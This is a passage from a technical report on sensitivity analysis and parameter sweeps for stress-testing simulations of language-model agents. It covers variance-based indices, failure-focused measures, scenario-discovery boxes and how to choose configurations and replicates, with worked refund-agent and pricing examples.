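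Another remedy is to treat the random seed as one more factor and run each configuration once. This takes n(k + 3) runs, and the seed's indices measure how much of the variance comes from chance. It works only if the seed controls all the randomness, which is rarely possible with a hosted language model. Even when it does, a trivial change to a prompt's wording can alter every word the model generates afterward, so the measured effect of a prompt factor will include some chance variation.

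When the tester can't control the randomness, a dummy factor that the simulation never uses is a good substitute. Noise adds the same expected amount to the numerator of every total index, and the dummy's numerator contains only noise, so the tester can subtract the dummy's numerator from the others and from the total variance. With ten real factors and 1,000 rows, this takes 13,000 single runs instead of the 240,000 needed for 20 replicates of each configuration. In the pricing example, the standard error of the channel's total index would rise from about 0.04 to 0.11, which is worth accepting for about a twentieth of the runs.

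*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) shows why chance and the other factors must vary together. The paper examines whether the results of learning programs with reward rules written by a language model depend more on the rule or on the training seed. An analysis anchored to single seeds gave shares of variance as high as 440%, which is impossible for parts of one total. For four of the tasks, the researchers also trained all 25 combinations of five rules and five seeds, which allows the variance to be split properly between rule and seed.

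### Linked factors and factors that are choices

The variance decomposition assumes that each factor can vary independently of the others, which is often untrue for agents. An agent in a group of eight can't have 20 contacts, and an agent in a ten-round game can't remember 15 rounds. Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, note that when factors depend on one another, first-order indices still make sense but total indices become hard to interpret. The simplest solution is to redefine the factors, for example by varying the share of possible contacts instead of their number, and the share of past rounds that agents remember instead of the number. If that isn't possible, the tester can treat the linked factors as one group and calculate a single index for it.

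Factors such as the model or the prompt layout have no numerical scale, but Sobol' indices don't need one. The tester lists the options and draws one at random for each row. In the Morris method, a step becomes a switch from one option to another, and the elementary effect is the difference in results. The choice of options matters as much as the choice of range does for a numerical factor. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) tested every combination of three models and three harnesses (the software around a model) on 100 coding tasks, and found that the harness can account for more variance than the model. But the researchers had picked three models with similar scores on a public leaderboard, so the model's effect was likely to be small.

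### Every combination in the Garbage Can Model

Borgonovo and colleagues propose a protocol for agent-based models that treats modelling choices and numerical parameters alike. The analyst picks an output, states the goal, lists the elements to vary, selects a method, assigns values and decides how to display the results. The goal might be to rank factors, find the direction of their effects, measure interactions or check whether a conclusion is robust. Their preferred design is a full factorial, which runs every combination of the chosen values and so includes a one-at-a-time sweep from every baseline.

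They demonstrated it on the Garbage Can Model, a classic simulation of how organisations make decisions. Participants, problems, solutions and opportunities to decide move at random over a grid. When a participant, a solution and an opportunity meet, the participant can make a decision, but the decision solves a problem only if one is also there and the solution is good enough. The output was the share of decisions that solved a problem.

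The researchers varied three rules and seven numerical parameters. The rules determined whether participants, problems and solutions could each reach any opportunity (anarchy) or only those that matched their rank (hierarchy). Four of the ten factors had two values and six had three, which makes 2⁴ × 3⁶ = 11,664 configurations. They ran each configuration with 100 seeds, for a total of about 1.17 million runs.

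On average, only 10.3% of decisions solved a problem. The rule for problems mattered most, followed by the number of opportunities and then the other two rules. The six parameters for ability, efficiency and difficulty mattered less, even when the researchers tested wider ranges. An analysis of numerical parameters alone would have missed the most important factor and the strongest interactions.

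The factorial design also showed that switching problems from anarchy to hierarchy lowered the share of useful decisions from about 11.5% to 9%, with no significant increase in any configuration. More opportunities raised the share on average but lowered it in 26.5% of comparisons. They always helped when problems followed hierarchy, but helped in only 47% of cases when problems followed anarchy. A manager who changed one factor at a time would have chosen anarchy for both problems and solutions, but the best combination was anarchy for problems and hierarchy for solutions.

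A tester who adopts this design should allow for the number of comparisons. For each two-valued factor, the researchers compared 5,832 pairs of configurations that differed only in that factor, testing each pair at the 5% level. A factor with no effect would produce about 290 significant differences by chance. The output was also an average over 100 seeds, so an outcome that occurs in one run in 1,000 would have almost no effect on it.

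### The cost for language-model agents

The Garbage Can Model runs quickly on an ordinary computer, but language-model agents don't. Ten factors and n = 1,000 require 1,000 × (10 + 2) = 12,000 configurations, or 240,000 runs with 20 replicates each. If 50 agents each act 50 times, with one model call per action, a run takes 2,500 calls and the whole analysis takes 600 million. That would cost $600,000 at a tenth of a cent per call and take about a week at 1,000 calls per second.

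*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models to simulate the participants in nine laboratory studies under 144 combinations of settings, which took more than four million interactions. The full analysis of 50 agents would need about 150 times as many interactions. But two agents playing a ten-round game make 20 calls per run, so the same analysis of that game would need 4.8 million calls. Researchers could therefore already run the analysis for small games.

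No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied the Morris method or Sobol' indices to a full set of assumptions about a group of language-model agents. Published studies mostly vary one factor at a time. Ye and colleagues changed one component at a time. *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026) varied only the temperature, testing six values with 15 runs each, and *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) changed one condition at a time with three replicates. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) observes that researchers in this field rarely do the sensitivity analysis they need.

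*EO-Agents* (2026) comes closest to a global analysis, with a small factorial experiment. Its three agents filter data, generate research hypotheses and judge those hypotheses. The researchers tried all eight ways of assigning GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the three roles, then split the variance in the judge's scores among the roles and their two-way interactions. The experiment shows how to handle a categorical factor, such as the choice of model, but it left out group size, memory and most of the other assumptions a stress test would vary.

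*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) has a much larger sample, 3,574 conversations between language models. The task, model, structure of the discussion and features of the conversation together explained 32.6% of the variance in creativity. This figure isn't comparable to a sum of Sobol' indices, because the conversation features are results of a run, not assumptions that a tester sets beforehand.

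The cost of model calls can also determine which configurations researchers examine. In *Eco3S* (2026), a framework for simulating societies, the need to limit the number of calls partly determined the population size and each agent's chance of responding. The historical simulations had 2,000 agents, each with a response probability of 0.05, which gives about 100 responses per step. A failure that occurs only when most agents respond at once would not appear in such a test.

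### What cheaper designs give up

The table compares designs for ten factors, with 20 replicates and 2,500 calls per run.

| Design | Configurations | Model calls | What the tester gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol' indices, n = 1,000 | 12,000 | 600 million | Separate indices for each interaction |
| Sobol' indices for three groups of factors, n = 1,000 | 5,000 | 250 million | Separate indices for factors in the same group |
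| Fractional factorial, two values per factor | 128 | 6.4 million | Middle values, and a clear split between two-way and three-way interactions |
| Morris method, ten paths | 110 | 5.5 million | Shares of variance, and which factors interact |
| Latin hypercube with rank correlation | 100 | 5 million | Effects that reverse direction, and unordered factors |

A Latin hypercube spreads a small sample evenly over each factor's range. *Age Group Sensitivity Analysis of Epidemic Models* (2025) explains the procedure. For a sample of N configurations, the tester divides each range into N equally probable intervals, draws one value from each interval, and combines the values of different factors at random. To calculate each factor's partial rank correlation with the result, the tester then replaces all values and results with their ranks, removes the linear influence of the other factors from both,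 and correlates what remains.

The paper cites a minimum sample of more than 4/3 times the number of factors, or 14 configurations for ten factors. That is enough to calculate the correlations but far too few to learn much, because a partial correlation must then exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.21 for 100 configurations. The method's main weakness, at any sample size, is that it detects only effects that mostly go in one direction. In the example with the two teams and their units, both correlations would be near zero. The method also can't rank three or more models or layouts that have no natural order.

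The Fourier amplitude sensitivity test (FAST) is another variance-based method. It varies all factors along one long path, each at its own frequency, and attributes to each factor the variance in the results at that factor's frequency and its multiples. The basic version estimates first-order indices with fewer runs than Saltelli sampling, but it misses interactions and needs an extension to estimate total indices. FAST also works poorly for unordered choices because they can't rise and fall smoothly. Chance variation between runs adds noise at every frequency.

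For expensive models, Borgonovo and colleagues suggest fractional factorials, which run a carefully chosen subset of all the combinations. With ten two-valued factors, a standard design of 128 configurations includes every combination of values for any four factors eight times, so it is certain to include the conditions for any failure that requires particular values of up to four factors. It can't include the conditions for a failure that occurs only when a factor is between its two tested values.

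The other designs that need few runs don't guarantee this. If the failure region covers one configuration in 1,000, the Morris method's 110 configurations have at most an 11% chance of including one in that region, and a Latin hypercube of 100 has about a 10% chance. The full Sobol' design has at least an 86% chance, because tables A and B alone contain 2,000 independent configurations. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (Norton, Bergman and colleagues, 2025) explains that a surrogate can reduce the computation needed for the indices. However, a surrogate can't be relied on to predict a failure unlike anything in the runs used to fit it.

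*'One size does not fit all'* (2020) argues that a model's purpose should determine the method. For a stress test on a limited budget, the Morris method is a sensible start, with the severity score as the output and a dummy factor to show the noise level. The tester should keep every factor with a large mean absolute effect or a large spread, then estimate Sobol' indices for those. With four remaining factors, a dummy, n = 500 and single runs, this second stage takes 3,500 runs, or 8.75 million calls. The tester should still vary the other six factors at random in a separate set of runs, rather than fix them at their usual values, because ten Morris paths can easily miss a factor that matters only in a small part of the input space.

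## Sensitivity measures for failures instead of averages

A correct variance-based analysis can still lead a tester to drop the factors that cause a rare failure, because an event that occurs in one configuration in 10,000 barely changes the variance. To find the causes of such an event, the tester has to analyse the failure instead of the overall output.

### How a correct analysis dismisses the cause

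Suppose a group of refund agents keeps approvals in memory for some time and receives cancellation messages after a delay. The tester varies order volume, memory length and message delay, each on a scale from 0 to 1 with all values equally likely. Daily loss rises in proportion to order volume, from $0 to $3,460, and this part of the loss has a variance of 1 when measured in thousands of dollars. The loss jumps by another $10,000 when memory length and message delay both exceed 0.99, because the agents then pay out on cancelled approvals.

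The jump occurs in 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, configurations and adds 10² × 0.0001, or 0.01, to the variance. Order volume therefore accounts for 99% of the variance, while memory length and message delay each have a first-order index of 0.0001 and a total index of just under 0.01. Testers often hold constant any factor whose total index is below 0.05 or 0.01, and either cut-off would exclude both causes of the failure from further testing. If the tester holds them at their usual values, no later run can fail.

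These indices are exact, so a larger sample wouldn't change the conclusion. A small sample can make it look even firmer, because it may contain no failing configurations. With Saltelli sampling and 1,000 rows, there is a two-in-three chance of this, and both total indices are then estimated as exactly zero.

### Indices on the failure event

The simplest remedy is to replace the output with an indicator, I, that equals 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. If F is the failure and P its probability, the variance of I is P(1 − P), and the indices become

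S_i = V[P(F | x_i)] / [P(1 − P)]

T_i = E[V(I | all factors except x_i)] / [P(1 − P)].

In the example, a failure is a loss above $5,000. The failure probability is 0.01 if the message delay exceeds 0.99, and 0 otherwise. This probability has a variance of about 0.00000099, and dividing by P(1 − P) gives a first-order index of about 0.01. The delay affects whether a failure occurs only when memory length exceeds 0.99, which happens 1% of the time. In those cases, the variance due to the delay is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. Averaged over all memory lengths, it is 0.000099, and the same division gives a total index of 0.99. Memory length has the same two indices, and order volume has zero for both.

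The total indices now identify both causes, but estimating them by plain sampling takes many runs. Seeing 100 failures takes about a million runs. Estimating one total index to within about 10% takes about 500,000 rows of Saltelli sampling, which means six million configurations when there are ten factors. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub, 2023) describes the usual estimators as often too slow to be practical for this purpose.

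They explain a cheaper way to get the first-order indices, using only a set of failures and an estimate of P. Bayes' rule gives P(F | x_i) = P × f(x_i | F)/f(x_i), where f(x_i) is the distribution from which the tester drew the factor and f(x_i | F) is its distribution among failures. It follows that

S_i = [P/(1 − P)] × V[f(x_i | F)/f(x_i)].

In the example, the ratio is 100 when the delay exceeds 0.99 and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 99, and the index is again 0.01. Calculating total indices requires the joint distribution of all the other factors among failures, which is practical to estimate only when there are few factors. Ehre and colleagues extend the method to linked factors, and use the same failures to calculate each factor's influence with and without its links to the others.

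Even exact indices may not separate the factors. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko et al., 2012) analysed a standard three-factor test function in which about 0.6% of configurations failed. With 500,000 evaluations, the estimated first-order indices were 0.02, 0.01 and 0.07, and the total indices were 0.82, 0.68 and 0.93. The factors clearly caused failures together, but the indices didn't show which values were dangerous. The indices worked better for screening out irrelevant factors. In another function with a failure rate of 1.4%, a factor with no effect had a total index of zero.

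Shapley effects divide each interaction equally among the factors involved, so the shares sum to 1. In the refund example, memory length and message delay would each get a share of 0.5. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) applies this method to failures when the factors are correlated.

Randomness in language-model agents can also make irrelevant factors look important. Suppose every configuration fails in one run in 1,000, so no factor affects the failure rate. If the tester runs each configuration once, every factor, even a dummy, will have an expected total index of 1. The dummy correction from the previous section is therefore essential for these agents.

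### Asking what would make the failure more common

Lemaître and colleagues propose a more practical question: how would the failure probability change if a factor had a different distribution? The tester can answer it without new runs by giving each failure a new weight:

P_new = (1/N) × Σ f_new(x_i)/f(x_i),

where N is the number of runs and the sum covers only those that failed. Suppose a customer's message delay exceeds 0.99 in 10% of cases instead of 1%. Each failure in the refund example then gets a weight of 10, and the failure probability rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

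The analysis of the three-factor function used a single sample of 100,000 runs, of which 614 failed. Moving the third factor's mean from the middle of its range almost to either end made failure about 11 times as likely. Raising the first factor's mean far enough almost eliminated failures. These results are more useful to a developer than three similar total indices because they show which changes in deployment would be dangerous.

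The method can't account for failures in parts of the range that the original sample missed. The results also become imprecise when a few failures get very large weights. Comparing factors is somewhat arbitrary too, since no change in message delay is obviously equivalent to adding ten agents.

Lemaître and colleagues also tried a method from structural engineering that takes much less computation. It searches for the most probable failing point and ranks factors by that point's direction from the centre. It needed only 50 evaluations of the three-factor function, but it estimated the failure probability as 0.54 instead of 0.006 and attributed all the importance to one factor. The method relies on one point to represent the whole failure region, which in this case had six separate parts.

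### Comparing whole distributions

Emanuele Borgonovo's δ, published in 2007, avoids variance by measuring how much the whole distribution of outputs changes when the tester learns the value of a factor:

δ_i = ½ E[∫ |f(y) − f(y | x_i)| dy].

δ is 0 if the factor has no effect, and it is never more than 1. It takes account of the whole output distribution, including the tails, but can still give little weight to rare failures. In the refund example, δ is only about 0.0002 for memory length and message delay, because the jump makes up just one ten-thousandth of the output distribution.

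The result changes if the tester compares the distribution of the factor instead. Derennes, Morio and Simatos (2019), in *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent and reliability-oriented sensitivity measures*, use the index

η_i = ½ ∫ |f(x_i) − f(x_i | F)| dx_i.

Failures occur only in the top 1% of the message delay range, so the η for message delay is 0.99. Memory length has the same η, and order volume has an η of 0. The index also works for unordered factors. For the choice of model, for example, the tester adds up the absolute differences between each model's share of all configurations and its share of failures, then halves the total.

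Regional sensitivity analysis, an older related method, measures how much a factor's distribution differs between failing and safe runs by taking the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves. Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, trace the method to 1980 work on environmental models. They consider the gap unsuitable for factors whose values have no natural order.

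All these comparisons need enough failures to estimate a distribution. If the tester sorts a factor's values into five equal bins, a factor with no effect will still have an average η of about 0.17 with 20 failures and 0.08 with 100, by chance. The tester should therefore compare each factor with a dummy factor that has no effect.

Single-factor measures can also miss interactions completely. In the earlier example of two teams that lose money when their units differ, each team uses metric units in half of all failures, just as it does in half of all runs. Both factors have an η of 0, although together they determine every failure. Comparing pairs of factors reveals the interaction, because only two of the four combinations of units appear among the failures, which gives the pair an η of 0.5. Ten factors have 45 pairs, which is manageable, but comparing larger combinations soon requires more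 failures than a tester is likely to have.

### What causes a failure and what makes it worse

Raguet and Marrel distinguish target sensitivity analysis, which measures how inputs affect whether the failure occurs, from conditional sensitivity analysis, which measures how they affect the output once it has occurred. In the refund example, memory length and message delay determine whether the jump occurs, and among failures, the loss varies only with order volume. A developer could therefore shorten the memory or the delay to prevent the failure, or cap the orders to limit the damage.

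Derennes and colleagues show how much sensitivity measures can differ, using a model with two factors. The output equals the first factor, plus the absolute value of the second if the first exceeds 3, and a failure is an output above 3. η is 0.999 for the first factor and 0 for the second. A conditional version of Borgonovo's index, calculated only within the failures, is 0.08 for the first factor and 0.77 for the second.

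Both kinds of analysis can use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which tests whether runs with similar factor values also tend to have similar outcomes. The tester first scores the similarity of every pair of runs with a kernel, such as

k(x, x') = exp[−(x − x')²/(2θ²)],

which is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The tester does the same for the outcomes, then centres each table of similarities so that every row and column averages zero. If K and L are the centred tables for n runs,

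HSIC = (1/n²) Σ K_ij L_ij,

where the sum covers all pairs of runs. Target analysis uses the failure indicator as the outcome. Conditional analysis keeps the original output but gives weight only to runs in or near the failure region.

HSIC needs no special sampling design, so a tester can apply it to runs left over from a sweep. *Statistical developments for target and conditional sensitivity analysis* applies HSIC to a simulated nuclear reactor accident and finds it more efficient than Sobol' indices. The results are harder to interpret, though. *Sensitivity analysis using Hilbert-Schmidt Indepencence Criterion (HSIC)*, from the documentation for the OpenTURNS software library, notes that the normalised indices don't sum to 1 and that there is no universal rule for choosing the width θ.

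The normalised index also shrinks as the failure probability falls. In the refund example, with θ equal to the factor's standard deviation, it is about 0.0003 for memory length and message delay. The tester therefore can't use a fixed cut-off. A better check is to shuffle the outcomes among the runs many times and see whether the real index is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

When failures are scarce, the tester can also give partial weight to near misses. For a failure threshold c, Raguet and Marrel use

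w(y) = exp[−max(c − y, 0)/(sσ)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the output and s sets how quickly the weight falls. With s = 0.2, the weight almost vanishes one standard deviation below the threshold.

Weighting near misses helps only if they have the same causes as failures. In the refund example with s = 1, order volume would explain about 97% of the variation in the weights, because ordinary losses come closer to $5,000 on busy days. The analysis would rank order volume first, although it has no effect on the failure. In Raguet and Marrel's tests, weighting improved the conditional analysis but had no clear benefit for the target analysis, and it made one target measure useless. They defined the worst 10% of outputs as critical, so each sample of 1,000 runs contained about 100 critical ones. Their results are therefore weak evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000 runs.

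### Describing failures with boxes

Sensitivity indices rank factors but don't tell a developer which settings to avoid. Scenario discovery, which policy analysts developed to find the conditions under which a plan fails, looks for simple boxes such as "more than 30 agents and a delay of over a minute". It judges each box by two numbers:

coverage = failures in the box / all failures

density = failures in the box / all configurations in the box.

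The usual algorithm, the patient rule induction method (PRIM), starts with a box that contains every configuration. At each step, it compares cutting a thin slice, often 5% of the remaining configurations, from either end of each factor's range, and makes the cut that leaves the highest density of failures. It stops when few configurations remain, and the tester chooses one of the boxes produced along the way.

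The earlier conformity example shows the trade-off. About a tenth of the combinations of conformity β and bias h allow a lasting bad state. These combinations form a region with a curved boundary, so no box can match it exactly.

| Conformity β | Bias h | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 1.60 (full range) | 0.05 to 0.35 (full range) | 100% | 10% |
| 1.21 to 1.60 | 0.05 to 0.167 | 100% | 51% |
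| 1.30 to 1.60 | 0.05 to 0.13 | 84% | 81% |
| 1.40 to 1.60 | 0.05 to 0.11 | 52% | Over 99% |

A developer who wants to prohibit dangerous settings should choose the second row, which covers every failure but also many safe combinations. The last row is best for reproducing the failure.

Boxes work best when a failure needs each of several factors to be high or low. They describe diagonal boundaries poorly, and a failure region with several separate parts needs several boxes. PRIM also has trouble with the two teams and their units, because no first cut raises the density above 50%.

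The search picks boxes with a high density of failures in the sample, so it tends to overestimate their true density. If a box contains three configurations and all three failed, the true density could still be as low as 37%, even before accounting for this selection. The tester should always estimate the density again with fresh runs inside the box. Language-model agents may pass some runs by luck even under the dangerous conditions, so the fresh runs also help measure how often the failure occurs under those conditions.

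### Sorting runs into regimes first

The team that built the harvesting model later developed a two-step method for simulations that can collapse. The first step identifies which factors determine whether the system survives, and the second identifies which factors affect the results if it does.

The method starts with a Latin hypercube of about 1,000 configurations. The researchers label each one as a survival or a collapse and train a support vector machine, a type of classifier, to predict the label. For a new configuration x, the classifier calculates

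Σ a_j y_j K(x_j, x) + b,

where y_j is the label (1 or −1) of training configuration x_j, K is a Gaussian kernel like the one above, and training sets the weights a_j and the constant b. The sign of the sum decides the predicted regime, so nearby configurations usually get the same prediction.

If the classifier isn't accurate enough, the researchers generate a pool of new candidates 100 times the size of the training set. They pick the 20 training points with the largest errors, run one new candidate near each, and retrain the classifier. This concentrates runs near the boundary between regimes. They repeat these steps until the classifier's F1 score exceeds 0.9 or the budget runs out. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that the classifier finds).

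The classifier is then cheap enough to evaluate huge numbers of configurations. For each factor, the researchers calculate how far it can move the probability of collapse:

R_i = max P(collapse | x_i) − min P(collapse | x_i),

where the maximum and minimum are over all values of the factor. In the second step, they keep only the surviving configurations and fit another surrogate to the size of the output. To rank the factors there, they use entropy, a measure of unpredictability, in place of variance. The first-order index is the share of the output's entropy that disappears when the factor is known, and a total version includes interactions.

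They applied this to a set of predator–prey equations, the harvesting model and a simulation of a Philippine tuna fishery, each with a test sample of 1,000 configurations.

| Model | Survived | F1 | Largest effects on survival (R) | Largest effect among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 139 | 0.96 | Density below which prey decline (0.62), predator death rate (0.44) | Predator death rate |
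| Harvesting | 243 | 0.87 | Energy cost of harvesting (0.47), energy gained per unit of resource and harvest limit (0.42 each) | Resource growth rate |
| Tuna fishery | 886 | 0.95 | Weight that new companies give to available sites (0.19), number of potential entrants and maximum amount of fish (0.15 each) | Maximum amount of fish |

The two steps produced different results in all three models. Over the full range of the predator–prey model, the prey threshold and the predator death rate seemed about equally important, with first-order entropy indices of 0.18 and 0.19. Among runs in which the populations survived, the indices were 0.15 and 0.38, so much of the threshold's influence came from its effect on survival. In the harvesting model, a higher harvest limit made survival more likely but reduced the population when it did survive. An average over all the runs would have mixed these opposite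 effects. In the fishery, the price of tuna strongly affected profit but hardly affected whether any vessels remained after 50 years. The arrival of new companies affected survival more because these companies replaced those that went bankrupt.

The F1 scores are less impressive than they look. The researchers appear to have calculated them for survival, since they report that F1 was undefined for a classifier that predicted collapse everywhere. If they did so for the fishery too, a classifier that always predicted survival would have scored 0.94, compared with their 0.95. At a failure rate of 1%, it would score 0.995. A tester should calculate precision and recall for failures instead. Precision is then the density of failures in the predicted failure region, and recall is the region's coverage of all failures.

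Collapse was also common in these models, at 86%, 76% and 11% of the test configurations. In the refund example, there is an 82% chance that 1,000 training and 1,000 test configurations would include no failures. The classifier would then predict safety everywhere and make no errors, so its results would give no reason for more runs. Even with a perfect classifier, R would be only 0.01 for memory length and for message delay, because the failure probability ranges from 0 to 0.01 as either one varies. Dividing the highest conditional probability by P is more informative for rare failures. Here the result is 100, so a delay above 0.99 makes the failure 100 times as likely as it is overall.

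Testers who can't define the regimes in advance can let an algorithm find them. *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models* (Rohr and Nardini, 2025) describes a method that summarises each run as a list of numbers, compresses the lists, groups similar runs with k-means and compares the factors between groups. In a tumour model with ten varied factors and 54,450 runs, the method found four patterns and four influential factors, broadly in line with a Sobol' analysis.

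Their criterion could miss a factor that matters only for a rare failure. They count a factor as influential if its distribution differs significantly in most pairs of groups. Four groups form six pairs, and only three of those include the failure group. A factor that only distinguished failures from the other groups would therefore differ in at most three pairs, which is not a majority. They also varied only two factors at a time in this dataset, so a failure that needs three changes could not appear.

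### Failures or a good score

None of these methods can find the cause of a failure that does not appear in the sample. An analyst can reweight failures, compare them or draw boxes around them, but if the sample contains none, the results are the same as for a system that never fails.

A tester may need very few failures to identify a sharply defined cause. Suppose the refund test had ten factors, eight of them irrelevant, and the tester found three failures. Memory length and message delay would be within the top 1% of their ranges in all three. There is only about a 0.2% chance that all three values of at least one irrelevant factor would also fall within a band that narrow. Estimating precise indices might take 100 failures, but the developer could learn what to fix from three. Plain sampling would need about 30,000 runs to find three, so most of the effort goes into obtaining failures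 by directed search or multilevel splitting, which later sections describe. But a search may return mostly failures of one kind, so their factor values don't necessarily represent all failures.

A good severity score can reveal the causes of failures even when no failures occur. In the refund example, the loss is a poor score because it gives no warning before the jump. A better score is how long agents keep relying on a cancelled approval, which the tester can read from the logs. An agent relies on the approval until it forgets it or hears of the cancellation, so this period is the smaller of memory length and message delay when both use the same time scale. Dividing the period by 0.99 gives a score that passes 1 exactly when the jump occurs.

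In an ordinary Sobol' analysis of this score, memory length and message delay each have a first-order index of 0.4 and a total index of 0.6, and both indices for order volume are zero. A few thousand runs would be enough to show this, even if none of them failed. But the tester has to suspect that old approvals are a problem before deciding to measure them.

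## Parameter sweeps: how many configurations, how many repeats, and cheaper substitutes

A parameter sweep runs the system at many configurations chosen in advance. It can supply the failures that the methods in the previous section need, or at least some near misses. The tester has to decide which configurations to run and how often to repeat each one. If the runs cost too much, the tester can replace some of them with a cheaper model.

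### Why grids stop working after a few factors

A grid, or full factorial, is the obvious design and runs every combination of the chosen levels. It works well for one or two factors, and the results are easy to plot. Rohr and Nardini tested pairs of factors in their tumour model at 11 levels each with 10 replicates, which took 11 × 11 × 10 = 1,210 runs per pair. Each further factor multiplies the number of runs by 11, so a grid over all ten factors would have taken about 259 billion runs.

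A grid also wastes most of its runs when only a few factors matter. Suppose the tester varies three factors at five levels each, and the agents fail only if the message delay falls in a narrow window that covers 5% of its range. The grid has 125 configurations but only five different delays, so if the window is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, the chance that one of them falls inside it is at most 26%. Using 125 random configurations tests 125 different delays and raises the chance to 99.8%. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, found that random trials were also more efficient than a grid for choosing neural network settings, largely because most of the settings hardly mattered.

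Random draws lose this advantage when a factor has only a few possible values, such as the choice of model. Software testers often use covering arrays for such factors, which are lists of configurations that include every combination of values for any two factors, or for any three or more if the tester can run enough configurations. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards agency, summarises studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two conditions caused most software failures, and nearly all failures involved six or fewer. Ten factors with five values each have 1,125 pairs of values. A covering array includes all of them, while a hundred random configurations would miss about 19 on average.

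That evidence comes from conventional software, which usually fails every time the conditions that trigger the failure are met. If a pair of settings makes agents fail in only 5% of runs, one run with that pair will probably pass. The tester would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

### Spreading configurations evenly

Random configurations cluster in some places and leave gaps in others. A Latin hypercube, described earlier, prevents this for each factor separately. A Latin hypercube of 100 configurations always includes a message delay in the top 1%, while 100 random configurations have a 63% chance of including one. But this advantage disappears when a failure depends on a combination of factors. In the refund example, memory length and message delay both have to be in the top 1%, and either design has only about a 1% chance of including such a configuration.

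Lin and Tang (2022), in *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs*, give the general result. If a tester estimates an average from n random configurations, the variance of the estimate is V(Y)/n. With a Latin hypercube it is approximately

V(Y) × (1 − Σ S_i) / n,

where the S_i are the first-order indices. The design therefore removes the variance that comes from single factors and leaves the part that comes from interactions. This would remove 76% of the variance for the average markup in the pricing example, but only about 2% for the failure rate in the refund example.

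A Latin hypercube can also be unbalanced by chance. In Lin and Tang's example with five configurations, the first two factors have a correlation of −0.7, so the points lie roughly along a diagonal and leave large areas empty. One remedy is to build the design from an orthogonal array. With four factors, nine configurations can then include every pairing of low, middle and high values for any two factors exactly once, compared with 81 configurations in a full grid.

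Low-discrepancy sequences are designed to cover combinations of factors evenly, as well as each single factor. Discrepancy measures how uneven a set of points is. It is the largest difference, across all boxes that start at the lowest corner of the configuration space, between the share of points inside a box and the box's share of the volume. The best-known examples are Sobol' sequences. In a good Sobol' sequence for ten factors, each successive block of 1,024 points has exactly one point in every combination of lower and upper halves of the factors' ranges. The tester can also extend the sequence at any time. With a Latin hypercube, the tester has to fix the sample size in advance, which *On optimal experimental designs for Sparse Polynomial Chaos Expansions* (2017) describes as the method's main difficulty.

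*Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* (2015) compares random points, Latin hypercubes and Sobol' sequences for estimating the averages of functions whose true averages are known. Kucherenko, Albrecht and Saltelli consider Sobol' sequences the safest choice when the type of function is unknown. Latin hypercubes did better only for some functions and small samples.

Their functions had no randomness, though, and spreading configurations evenly doesn't reduce the chance variation between runs of language-model agents. The full theoretical advantage also requires more than about e^k points for k factors, or about 22,000 points for ten factors. The sequences can do well with fewer points if only some factors matter. Lin and Tang call good coverage of many dimensions with few points "a very ambitious, if not hopeless, undertaking". A Sobol' sequence is a sensible default for a stress test, but for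 failures that need several factors at once, the number of configurations matters much more than their arrangement.

### The chance that a sweep sees a failure

As before, let v be the share of configurations in the failure region and p the chance that a run inside it fails. If the tester runs r replicates of a configuration inside the region, they all pass with probability (1 − p)^r. A randomly chosen configuration therefore reveals the failure with probability v[1 − (1 − p)^r], and the chance that a sweep of n random configurations reveals it at least once is

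1 − {1 − v[1 − (1 − p)^r]}^n.

The table applies this to a budget of 10,000 runs and three failures that each occur in one run in 2,000 overall.

| Failure | 10,000 configurations, 1 run each | 2,000 configurations, 5 runs each | 500 configurations, 20 runs each | 100 configurations, 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 1%, p = 5% | 99% | 99% | 96% | 63% |
| v = 0.05%, p = 100% | 99% | 63% | 22% | 5% |
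| v = 100%, p = 0.05% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The expected number of failing runs is five in every cell, but with replicates, those failures tend to come from the same few configurations. With 100 configurations and v = 1%, the sweep includes one dangerous configuration on average and has a 37% chance of including none. Replicates do no harm in the last row because every configuration is equally dangerous. A tester who doesn't know which kind of failure to expect should run each configuration once.

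Whatever the shape of the failure region, r runs of one configuration are at least as likely to miss a failure as single runs of r different configurations. Let F be the failure chance of a randomly chosen configuration. The chance that all r runs pass is E[(1 − F)^r] if they repeat one configuration and (E[1 − F])^r if each uses a different one. By Jensen's inequality, the first is never smaller than the second.

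The argument depends on a new configuration costing no more than a repeat. Suppose a person has to write a new scenario for each configuration, and each scenario costs as much as ten runs. The same budget then covers either 909 configurations with one run each, which have a 37% chance of revealing the first failure in the table, or 333 configurations with 20 runs each, which have an 88% chance.

Even when new configurations take no extra resources, the tester should reserve some runs to repeat any configuration that fails or comes close. Using 9,000 runs on new configurations and 1,000 on repeats, instead of all 10,000 on new configurations, lowers the chance of seeing at least one failure only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Two hundred repeats of a configuration that fails 5% of the time would measure its failure rate to within about 3 percentage points.

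### Why sensitivity indices need repeats

Repeats matter more for sensitivity indices, which compare the average results of different configurations. Kouye and Mazo (2022), in *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators*, show how large the error is if the tester averages r replicates per configuration and makes no correction for noise. As the number of configurations grows, the estimated first-order index approaches

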